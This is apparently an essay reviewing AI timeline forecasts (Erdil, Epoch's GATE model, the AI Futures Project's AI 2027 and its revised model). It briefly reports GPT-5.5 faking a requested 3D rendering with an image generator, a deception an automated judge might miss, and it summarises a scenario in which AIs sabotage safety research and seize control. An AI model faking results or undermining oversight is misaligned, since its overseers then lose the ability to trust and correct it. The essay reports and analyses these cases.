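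Erdil accepts that AI workers have advantages no person has, and that these will matter in the long run. A company can train one and run as many copies as it has chips for, and it can replace its most productive people first. But AI already had these advantages in 2025, when the industry was earning perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year with a few million H100-equivalent chips, each about as powerful as a brain. That is about $10,000 per chip, close to the world's economic output per person, and he thought the figure might even fall by 2030.

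The coincidence is striking, but it involves AI that couldn't yet do most jobs, so it is weak evidence of what a chip would earn running AI that could. The average also includes chips that were training new models and so produced nothing to sell.

Erdil's expectation about speed has already failed for some agentic work. The Center for AI Safety reports that AI finishes some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the Latent.Space newsletter's test of the OpenAI model of that name, describes the model as an AI engineer for hire at under $6 an hour. Erdil could answer that programming is a recent human skill, where his theory allows AI a large advantage, and that the expensive tasks will be the ones AI can't do yet. That answer is consistent, but it means nobody can test his claim about cost until AI learns those tasks.

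### What AI had learned by late 2026

AI has made the clearest gains in coherence over long tasks, at least in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes success on very large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. In September 2026, less than a year and a half after the interview, Latent.Space found that GPT-6 Astra could deploy and debug entire systems and stay coherent over billions of words and word fragments in a single run.

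Erdil and Besiroglu had proposed a test of agency. Patel asked what would persuade them that they were wrong, and Besiroglu said that AI would have to download an arbitrary game from the online shop Steam and finish it. The game should be new enough that AI had seen no tutorials for it, and perhaps no earlier version. Erdil had just been discussing Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red*, in which it got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon although it could explain how to get through. Patel thought Claude only needed to connect its knowledge to its actions, and Erdil asked whether that was easy.

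It turned out to be easier than they expected. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game with long chains of decisions, to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The models had to operate the game through its screen, without help. Because the internet is full of advice about the original game, Epoch's researchers also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, against about 95% for top human players.

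This differs slightly from Besiroglu's test because the sequel resembles a famous game. ARC-AGI-3 avoids that problem by using small, unfamiliar games without instructions. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model got that score with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the standard set-up that every company's models can use. Even the lower score shows considerable skill at working out new rules. Besiroglu had said that passing his test would substantially change his view, so results this close to it should move his date earlier.

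Multimodal understanding had improved least. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety still counted operating professional software with a screen and mouse among the agents' weakest skills, and they could not playtest a real-time game. For one architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from it. It built a crude, untextured model and faked the picture with an image generator. An automated judge might well have missed this, because catching it required opening the 3D file and looking at the shapes. GPT-5.5's success rate was 17.9% according to the researchers' automated judge and 6.3% according to human judges.

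Those results predate GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. At Besiroglu's rate of one new ability every three years, AI would have been about halfway to the next one by autumn 2026. By then, it could stay coherent through long software tasks and showed much of the agency in games that he had asked for. He had also asked for both abilities to work very broadly, and they did not yet do so in Epoch's own office.

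## The thirty-year forecast for faster economic growth

In March 2025 Erdil thought it would take 30 to 40 years for economic growth to stay above 5% a year for a couple of years. He settled on about 35, which puts his median around 2060, or 2055 at the earliest. That was about five years later than the date he then gave for the full automation of remote work. His date is late even though he expects AI to change the economy far more than most economists do. He thinks a laboratory breakthrough can't bring about this change. It depends, in his view, on AI doing ordinary work in every industry and on reinvesting the proceeds in more chips, factories and data.

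### Growth from ordinary work

Besiroglu told Patel that talk of an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines supplied far more power, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed in the same period, and people moved to cities. Besiroglu thinks these changes may have mattered just as much, and he expects very capable AI to be one change among many. Erdil makes the same point with the example of Thomas Edison. A light bulb was useless in 1870 because homes had no electricity, and Edison grew rich by getting people to make the investments that made the bulb worth buying.

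AI company heads Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Sam Altman (OpenAI) usually stress research instead, and all three have singled out faster science as one of AI's greatest benefits. Erdil and Barnett argued against this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Companies' research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and publicly funded research about the same, so together they explain roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how.

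By this accounting, adding 1% to the workforce raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of adding 1% to research. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. A company with AI that could do any job would therefore earn most by selling it for ordinary work.

The one-fifth figure probably understates research's contribution, because firms bought much of that new equipment only after research had made it worth buying. Crediting research with that equipment too raises its share to about a third in a standard growth model. Research's share of past growth also doesn't show what a thousandfold increase in researchers would do. Erdil replies that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. The Duke of Wellington reckoned Napoleon's presence to be worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons in one army would not have been worth 400,000.

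In this account, growth comes from reinvestment. Wages make up 60 to 65% of the world's income, so labour is the most important input, and it is also the one that money can't quickly expand. A country that saves more can build more factories, but it can't quickly add workers. Once AI can do people's work, owners can reinvest profits in chips to run more AI workers. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast interview *How Close Are We to AGI?*, Erdil imagined a world with a thousand AI workers for every person. He said living standards would rise dramatically even if research stood still.

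### The debate with Barnett

Barnett, who co-wrote the essay on broad automation, agrees with Erdil about the mechanism but not about when it starts. Barnett's median forecast put 5% annual growth 10 to 15 years away, between 2035 and 2040, and 30% annual growth about 20 years away or slightly more.

The 5% growth threshold is much higher than it sounds. Erdil's median estimate was that AI would make output in 2030 about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been, which adds roughly one percentage point a year to growth. US growth was then 2 to 2.5% a year, so AI would have to add 2.5 to 3 percentage points a year for about two years to reach the milestone. Erdil's estimate was still about ten times as large as that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add only about half a percent to output over ten years.

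Much like Besiroglu, Barnett based his case on a count of the abilities AI still lacked. If only three or four major ones were missing, he argued, 10 to 15 years should be enough. Erdil replied, as Besiroglu later would, that computing power couldn't keep growing as fast as it had. Barnett called this a very good point, but still thought that AI able to keep track of a long project would be a huge change by itself, because most jobs depend on accumulated context. Erdil agreed that such AI could easily earn trillions of dollars a year, and both thought this would fall short of explosive growth.

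Erdil and Barnett also interpret AI's mistakes differently. They discussed a puzzle by Colin Fraser, who tests the limits of language models. The puzzle has a row of numbered files, one of which contains a password, and opening a file costs a dollar. If any file is empty, all the lower-numbered ones are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but the models opened files at random. Erdil took this as a sign that the models lacked a kind of everyday reasoning that training on mathematics hadn't supplied. Barnett expected developers to fix such problems within a few years, because he had already been surprised by how well skills transferred from one kind of text to another.

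Erdil said that rapid improvement at unfamiliar games would change his mind more than revenue growth had. AI improved rapidly at such games in 2026, so by Erdil's standard, Barnett was closer to the truth on this point.

Part of the gap between Erdil's and Barnett's forecasts comes from their initial expectations rather than AI's recent record. Before he studied the subject, Erdil might have guessed that economic growth of 30% a year was 200 years away, while Barnett would have guessed that it would arrive in the late 21st century.

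Both men put a relatively large share of the probability of transformation in the first ten years. Erdil thought AI was more likely to gain the abilities it lacked in the next five years than in any other five-year period, because computing power would be growing fastest then. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by 2030, or 20 to 25% if computing power drives progress. Barnett gave a higher figure. These estimates are for AI's abilities, and faster growth would require further steps. Barnett's median implies that the chance of faster growth by 2035 is not far below one half.

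### Why growth would come after remote work

Erdil expects faster growth to come later because much work cannot be done remotely. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so more than half goes to people who cook, build, nurse, drive and repair. He expects AI to learn physical skills last. A shortage of chips would also slow the automation of office work. He estimated that the world had only about one chip as powerful as a human brain for every thousand people, so AI companies would have to use them for the best-paid jobs first and wait for factories to make more. Building power stations and changing laws and working habits would take time too.

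A rough calculation suggests that the wait for faster growth might be short or nonexistent. It assumes that AI takes over remote jobs completely, chips are plentiful, the amount of other equipment stays the same, and a shortage of physical work holds back the rest of the economy fairly strongly (an elasticity of substitution of one half). US output then roughly doubles if office workers can move into physical jobs, and rises by about 45% if none of them can. Spread over ten years, the doubling adds 7 to 8 percentage points a year and the smaller rise adds nearly 4, and either would push growth past 5%. Spread over twenty years, only the doubling would.

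Economic growth could pass 5% before AI can do every remote task, if firms adopt it within a decade. A five-year delay between that capability and faster growth makes sense only if adoption is slow or chips are scarce, and Erdil expects both. In April 2025 he moved his median forecast for AI that can do all remote work to about 20 years away. If the same five-year gap applies, his forecast for growth above 5% would now be around 2050.

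### How the GATE model works

While at Epoch, Erdil was the lead author of its model of this process, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. In the model, investment funds AI, AI adds to output, and output funds further investment.

The first step turns spending into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The spending can go to chips, research into better chips, or research into better software. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, and building very quickly costs extra.

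The second step sets the share of tasks that AI can do. The model has a requirement, T, which is the effective compute that a training run needs before AI can do everything. It also has a gap, g, which is the number of tenfold increases between the point where automation starts to matter and T. Between those points the share rises in a straight line with each tenfold increase. If almost nothing is automated at the start, the formula is

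share automated = 1 − (log₁₀ T − log₁₀ C) / g

where C is the effective compute of the largest training run, with an allowance for letting the AI think longer when it is used. The default for T is 10^36 operations. With a gap of ten, automation begins at 10^26 and each tenfold increase adds 10% of tasks. With a gap of five, it begins at 10^31 and each adds 20%. Erdil mentioned both rates as possibilities.

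The third step counts "digital workers". For each task that AI can do, the model divides the computing power assigned to the task by the amount needed to do one person's work, then adds the result to the number of people doing the task. Harder tasks need more computing power per digital worker.

The fourth step combines all the tasks into a single quantity of labour, then combines that with buildings, machines and land to give output. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The following table shows the effect with illustrative figures, which assume unlimited digital workers for every automated task and the same elasticity of one half.

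| Share of tasks automated | Labour input if displaced people move to other tasks | Labour input if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 16 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

If nobody can change jobs, unlimited AI for half of all tasks only doubles the labour input. The largest gains come from automating the last few tasks. Output rises by less than labour does until the economy has built enough machines for all the new workers to use.

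In the fifth step, the economy divides its output between consumption and investment, and the investment goes back to the first step. More chips automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for still more chips. An imaginary planner makes these decisions to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

### Why Erdil's date is later than his model's

According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. Erdil said in the Future of Life Institute interview that the default settings lead to full automation in perhaps 10 to 15 years, with considerable economic effects after three or four. Those dates are far earlier than his own forecast, though he gave both in the same spring.

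He said GATE is meant to show people when their assumptions don't fit together, and he doesn't treat it as a prediction. Someone might expect fast software progress and rapid investment without noticing that together they imply an early date. Anyone who dislikes the result must then say which setting is wrong, and Erdil has named several that may be.

Erdil's biggest doubt is about software. Algorithms for language models improve about threefold a year, which multiplies effective compute 59,000 times in a decade. In GATE, all of that counts as progress towards full automation. Erdil suspects that some of it may not, just as better chess programs in the 1990s did little to bring general intelligence closer. The decade's gain amounts to nearly five tenfold increases, and if only half of them count, it drops to about 240 times. If each tenfold increase automates 10 to 20% of tasks, that loss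 would leave between a quarter and a half of all tasks unautomated.

Hardware can't easily make up the shortfall in computation. GATE's list of limitations cites earlier work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. If the requirement is 10^36, better algorithms would have to supply at least the remaining factor of 100,000.

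Erdil also expects spending on computing power to slow around 2030, when the largest projects become too expensive. Only a much larger economy could then sustain the growth in spending. He noted that OpenAI was forecasting revenue of $100 billion for 2029 and called this nowhere near enough. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure in 2026, so revenue is growing faster than he allowed for, but it is still only about a thousandth of world output. He thought a slowdown at the end of the decade was most likely, with full automation perhaps ten years after that or later.

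The model leaves out other obstacles too. It has no limit on data, whereas Erdil thinks data may be the main thing AI lacks. In the debate he gave a probability of more than 80% that a trillion words or word fragments of models making and carrying out plans could easily be enough to turn existing models into capable agents, but nobody had such data or a clear way to produce it. *GATE* also treats physical and mental tasks alike, although AI has advanced more slowly in the physical world. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance that automation will succeed and invests for everyone's benefit, which real companies don't do. Users can switch on corrections for both assumptions.

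These are good reasons to expect a later date than 2034, but none of them points specifically to 2055 or 2060. Erdil arrived at those dates by judgement, based on the abilities he thinks are missing and a general expectation that things take longer than models suggest. GATE supports his account of how growth will happen much better than it supports his date.

### A late start followed by very fast growth

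Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to arrive late but to have large economic effects, while others who expect a late arrival usually expect modest ones. Patel's summary of their interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, describes an economy that doubles every year or two, which means growth of roughly 40 to 100% a year. Epoch's essay is slightly more cautious and suggests growth perhaps ten times as fast as today's, or faster.

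Reinvestment can produce such rates once AI does all the work. Suppose chips, robots and factories worth $100 produce $60 a year after repairs, and their owners reinvest two-thirds of that. The stock then grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years. In GATE, growth levels off at a high rate after full automation because the model holds general productivity constant. Erdil expects productivity to rise too, so he considers the model's estimate of the boom's size conservative, even though its dates are earlier than his.

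The main objection to using growth as the milestone is that AI could change who holds power long before it raises measured economic growth. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. In some of its simulations, AI goes from doing all AI research to far surpassing the best people at almost everything within months. The growth milestone requires a couple of years of fast growth, so it couldn't be met until well after such a change.

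In Epoch's essay, Erdil and Barnett reply that research is too varied to be automated early. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs, and the public will have noticed. They call this a "general automation explosion".

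That argument works for medicine, but it is hardest to apply to AI research, because most AI experiments run on computers. The essay also argues that companies have little reason to use AI for research, since most of the benefit goes to other people. Erdil conceded in the Future of Life Institute interview that this applies less to AI companies, which keep some of the gains from improving their own software. He answered "Initially, yes" when the interviewer suggested that these companies would automate machine-learning research first because it pays so well.

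The essay also concedes that AI that fully automated research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Three points would take the United States past 5%. So the late date for faster growth depends on research being about as hard to automate as everything else.

Events up to late 2026 fit the order of events predicted by the AI Futures Project better than the order predicted by Epoch. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, while AI agents still failed at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The large waves of job losses that Epoch expected to warn the public had not come before this speedup. But AI had not taken over research completely, so Epoch's prediction could still come true.

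## The AI Futures Project's longer model of December 2025

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, introduced many people to the idea that AI would automate AI research before most other work. It came with a mathematical model of when AI would take over coding. In December the AI Futures Project replaced that model, and under Lifland's settings the predicted date moved about five years later. Most of the change came from correcting the earlier model, and little came from news about AI.

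### The scenario and its year

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents keep getting better at programming. In early 2026 they make its software research 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. By early 2027 they have almost automated coding, and China steals the company's leading model. Within about another year the AIs improve themselves until they far surpass the best people at every mental task. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. If they don't, AI controls nearly everything by 2030 and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If they slow down for a few months and switch to safer methods, the American AI turns out to share human goals.

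In the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026), Lifland said the group wrote the scenario because people talked about AI takeover without working out what one would look like. Most of the details in a scenario this specific will be wrong. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs have in the story.

*AI 2027* centres on 2027 because that was the median AGI forecast of Kokotajlo, who led the project, when work began in early 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but redating the story would have taken a lot of work, and he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. Lifland's median was 2031. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, called it an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which implies roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

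*Comments on AI 2027*, an early critique, called the scenario's title very odd. The forecasters' own median dates for superhuman coding ran from 2028 to 2033, so by their own estimates, events would probably discredit the warning just before people needed it. But a step-by-step scenario leaves out unforeseeable delays, so it tends to finish before the median date. That is a decent defence of the scenario, though the title is too short to explain it.

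### The first model and its critics

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, a milestone harder to reach than an Automated Coder. The company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

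They tried two methods. For the time-horizon method, they started with the 15-minute tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time, and assumed that this length doubled every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. For the "benchmarks and gaps" method, they estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and added time for each remaining obstacle, such as coping with a very large codebase. Forecasters from FutureSearch supplied their own estimates. The table gives medians for a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets.

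| April 2025 forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz attributed FutureSearch's later date to a different view of what the leading companies still had to solve. For example, FutureSearch's forecasters thought AI would need about 18 months of progress, at the 2024 rate, to learn to work without ready-made tests for its code. Lifland estimated six months and Jurkovic three.

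In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code and, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), objected most strongly to the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, any number of doublings takes no more than 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years.

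The starting horizon has little effect on when such a curve reaches ten working years. Getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings and 37 months, while getting there from 15 nanoseconds takes 52 doublings but only 45 months. A Reddit user who ran the code from 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

METR's data weren't enough to determine the shape of the trend either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the data, each with three parameters, and found that they matched the past almost equally well. But by 2030, the length of tasks AI could complete was infinite on one curve and only a few months on the other.

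Other objections concerned how the group had presented its work. The forecasters had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but their simulations used dates they had estimated by judgement. A graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. They defended using judgement where data were missing. They said the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would stay above 10% even without the built-in acceleration. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their overall median significantly, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly might. Lifland also conceded to another reader that the model's many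 free parameters were a reason to distrust the forecast.

*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's work but argued that it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. In one case, though, checking the model against past data would have exposed a real error. titotal had taken the part of the model that covers AI's help with research, run it backwards in time, and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they hadn't looked deeply into this objection and that the speed-up seemed reasonable.

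In December Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in that part of the code. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder arrives, the speed halfway there should be 1.87 times normal, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made the model's median about nine months too early. The intended formula never falls below 1, so it could not have produced the strange result for 2022.

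### How the new model works

The December model still relies on METR's time horizons, but only to set a target for effective compute, as one author explained in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). METR's trend links time horizons to dates. The model converts each date into effective compute, then extends the trend until the time horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The effective compute at that point becomes the target. If chips or staff grow more slowly than before, effective compute does too, and the Automated Coder arrives later.

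The rest of the model determines how quickly a leading company reaches the target. A reader who had spent about an hour with the team set out the main equations, which in words are:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and on the chips available for experiments. Neither substitutes well for the other, so a company with unlimited AI programmers would still have to wait for its chips to run experiments. Extra programmers also get in each other's way, and under the model's default settings, quadrupling coding labour only doubles its effect.

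The model assumes that a one-in-a-thousand researcher's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, yields 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher's. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, starting with the weakest. The exponent β sets how much harder software becomes to improve as the easy improvements run out.

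These parts form a loop. As effective compute grows, AI automates a larger share of coding tasks, following an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at the target. The extra coding labour allows more experiments, which make software more efficient and raise effective compute again. Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain parameter from the range the forecaster considers plausible. The arrival dates from many simulations form the forecast's distribution.

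The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of the most important parameters is the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, which Lifland set at about 125 years of human work. The reader who summarised the equations thought that even three years would be complete overkill, and one of Lifland's colleagues agreed that 125 was too high and had chosen a lower figure.

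The December model also kept the accelerating curve from the first model. Kokotajlo argued for the curve in replies to readers of the AI Futures Project, and invented numbers can illustrate his argument. Suppose an AI begins a task 10 points ahead of a person because it knows more, but the person's work improves by 10 points an hour. If the AI's work improves by 5 points an hour, the person catches up after 2 hours. If it improves by 9 points an hour, the person needs 10 hours, and at 9.9 points an hour, 100 hours. At 10 points an hour, the person never catches up, and the AI is the better choice for tasks of any length. Steady improvement in the AI could therefore make its time horizon grow faster and faster.

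One reader, a physicist, objected that the required horizon need not be infinite. An engineer spends about ten years writing software over a whole career, the physicist argued, so a forecaster could keep ordinary exponential growth and lower the requirement. Kokotajlo called this view reasonable, and users can enter it in the model.

With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the model forecasts an Automated Coder in 2034 if time horizons grow at a steady exponential rate, five years later than if their growth accelerates. If that steady rate is a doubling every four months or so, as it had been recently, the forecast is 2030. titotal's main objection therefore still applies to the new model, because the choice of curve can change the forecast by several years and the data can't yet show which curve is right.

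### Why the date moved by five years

The AI Futures Project compared the two models by setting every parameter to Lifland's median. With accelerating time horizons, the old time-horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model gave December 2031. The group attributed the difference of almost five years to four causes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
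| Weaker effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The size of the delay depends partly on which forecasts are compared. It is three and a quarter years when measured from September 2028, the date the old method gave with steady exponential growth. Kokotajlo told a reader of the AI Futures Project that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

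The two-year item combines two corrections. The first lowers the estimate of how much AI speeds up research on the way to a superhuman coder, and the bug accounts for about half of that reduction. The second adds diminishing returns to software research, which the old model had accidentally left out. In the old model, AI that doubled the pace of research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency.

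A hypothetical company shows why that is wrong. Its software efficiency starts at 1, and each unit of research adds 1. The company keeps hiring and buying chips, so it does 1 unit of research in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. Efficiency doubles every year, but only because research doubles too. Suppose AI then permanently doubles the amount of research the company does each year.

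| After | Without AI's help | With AI's help, no diminishing returns | With AI's help and diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 years | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 years | 8 | 64 | 15 |
| 4 years | 16 | 256 | 31 |

The company's lead over where it would have been keeps growing if there are no diminishing returns, but never quite reaches one year if there are. This example uses a β of 1 for simplicity. A single boost from AI is therefore not enough to keep progress accelerating. AI's contribution to research must keep increasing, and it may well do so.

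The delay for experiments has a similar cause. The old model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so more AI programmers always meant proportionately more research. In the new model, the AI programmers soon run short of chips for experiments.

News about AI explains much less of the shift. The clearest example, slower growth in 80% time horizons than Lifland expected, accounts for 0.6 of the five years. Even if all the new parameter estimates and the slower projected growth of computing power and staff count as news, the total is two years. The AI Futures Project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

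The December announcement is therefore evidence that such models are unreliable, not that AI progress had stalled. Several people had worked on the first model for months and many more had read it, yet its omissions made a three-year difference to its forecast. The new model is more carefully built, and it still gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old method's median date.

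### What Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded

In Lifland's simulations, the median arrival date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. His own median is mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. He chose a later median mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and doesn't treat training data as a separate bottleneck. He had made a similar adjustment in April, when he put the superhuman coder in 2030 although the model's estimate was December 2028, and he was glad he had.

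The simulations put Lifland's 90th percentile at 2062, but they provide little support for any date that late. The group's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. METR's data begin in 2019, so by that rule the trend is a guide until the early 2030s. Lifland's long tail mostly reflects his doubt about whether the trend will hold.

Lifland's median date for TED-AI (AI that equals top experts at virtually all mental work) was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and the automation of the wider economy, both of which he expected to speed up the last stage.

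Contrary to the model, Kokotajlo felt that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong, kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions. FutureSearch gives his January 2026 median for coding as late 2029. His median for TED-AI was December 2030.

Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early AI, also gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, without specifying an exact milestone, and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. The group uses "AGI" loosely, but in the history of its own forecasts it treats the term as equivalent to TED-AI.

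He still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, about two years later than in the scenario. In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. By then the group had begun to move its dates earlier again.

### How the press reported the change

The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* reported the new model as a postponement. The *Guardian*'s headline said that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The group replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

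Some articles had implied that the group was once confident in a 2027 arrival. Several compared the scenario's date, which was the most likely year, with a date that the new model produced from median settings. Some also attributed the new date to Kokotajlo, although the website was showing Lifland's settings at the time. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. Even an admiring reader of the December announcement thought the forecast had moved back four years, from 2027 to 2031, and lost some trust in the forecasters. The group contacted every publication, but only one answered, and it denied that anything was wrong.

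The clarification includes a history of both men's medians for AGI, so forecasts of the same milestone can be compared. The group reconstructed some of the early figures from other statements.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
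| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed his median back by about two and a half years and Lifland pushed his back by about three and a half. Lifland attributed his July change to corrections to the first model and to evidence that AI was helping programmers less than the programmers believed. His November change followed early results from the new model. These changes are large for nine months but small compared with the earlier shifts toward shorter timelines. Lifland had brought his median forward by almost thirty years between 2021 and April 2025, and the delay only returned it to about where it had been in mid-2024.

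## The technical doubts that moved forecasts later in 2025

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later mainly because it had corrected a forecasting model. Other forecasters moved theirs in 2025 because of what they were learning about AI, particularly reasoning models. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, set out these forecasters' reasons in January 2026, just as opinion was turning back towards early dates. Events have since tested most of those reasons.

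### How far the dates moved

The date Metaculus users forecast for strong AGI moved 28 months later in about a year, from July 2031 to November 2033. The remaining wait they expected therefore grew by more than a year.

FutureSearch found that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, like Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved to later dates between early 2025 and early 2026. It sorts forecasts into four rough dates, so some changes it places in late 2025 came in January 2026. The Metaculus forecast moved about as much as Kokotajlo's and roughly a year less than Lifland's.

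Interviews on the Dwarkesh Podcast added to the doubts. In October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was still a decade away. In November Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said AI models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

### Skills that did not carry over

Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded. This suits mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. Early in 2025, many people in the industry hoped the resulting skill would carry over to messier work. There was some precedent for this, since training models to follow instructions had improved them at almost everything users asked for.

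By late 2025, the hope that reasoning models' gains in mathematics and code would transfer to other tasks had faded. The models had become much better in those two areas, but they still couldn't book a flight or organise a successful event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had moved his own forecast later, because he had seen such a transfer as one plausible route to very fast progress and now thought it was no longer possible.

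Ord offers an explanation in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text and picks up thousands of subjects its makers never had in mind. Reinforcement learning tends to produce deep skill in a narrow area. Training a DeepMind system on one Atari game, for example, usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Ord therefore expected new models to show surprising untrained abilities less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 had.

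In December 2025, programmers found that they could hand whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, a new Anthropic model. Karpathy, who had dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October, now compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the change to more data and computing power, which made mistakes at each step rarer. This can suddenly make long tasks feasible. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step increases that to 90%.

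AI companies had made coding agents their top priority and trained models directly for that work, so better agents don't show that skills had started to transfer from one kind of task to another. Skills may still transfer poorly, but that supports a long wait only if companies can't train the other skills directly too. Wiblin says outsiders still don't know how much training on checkable tasks helps with other tasks, and the 2026 tests of messy work give only partial evidence.

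### The cost of thinking longer

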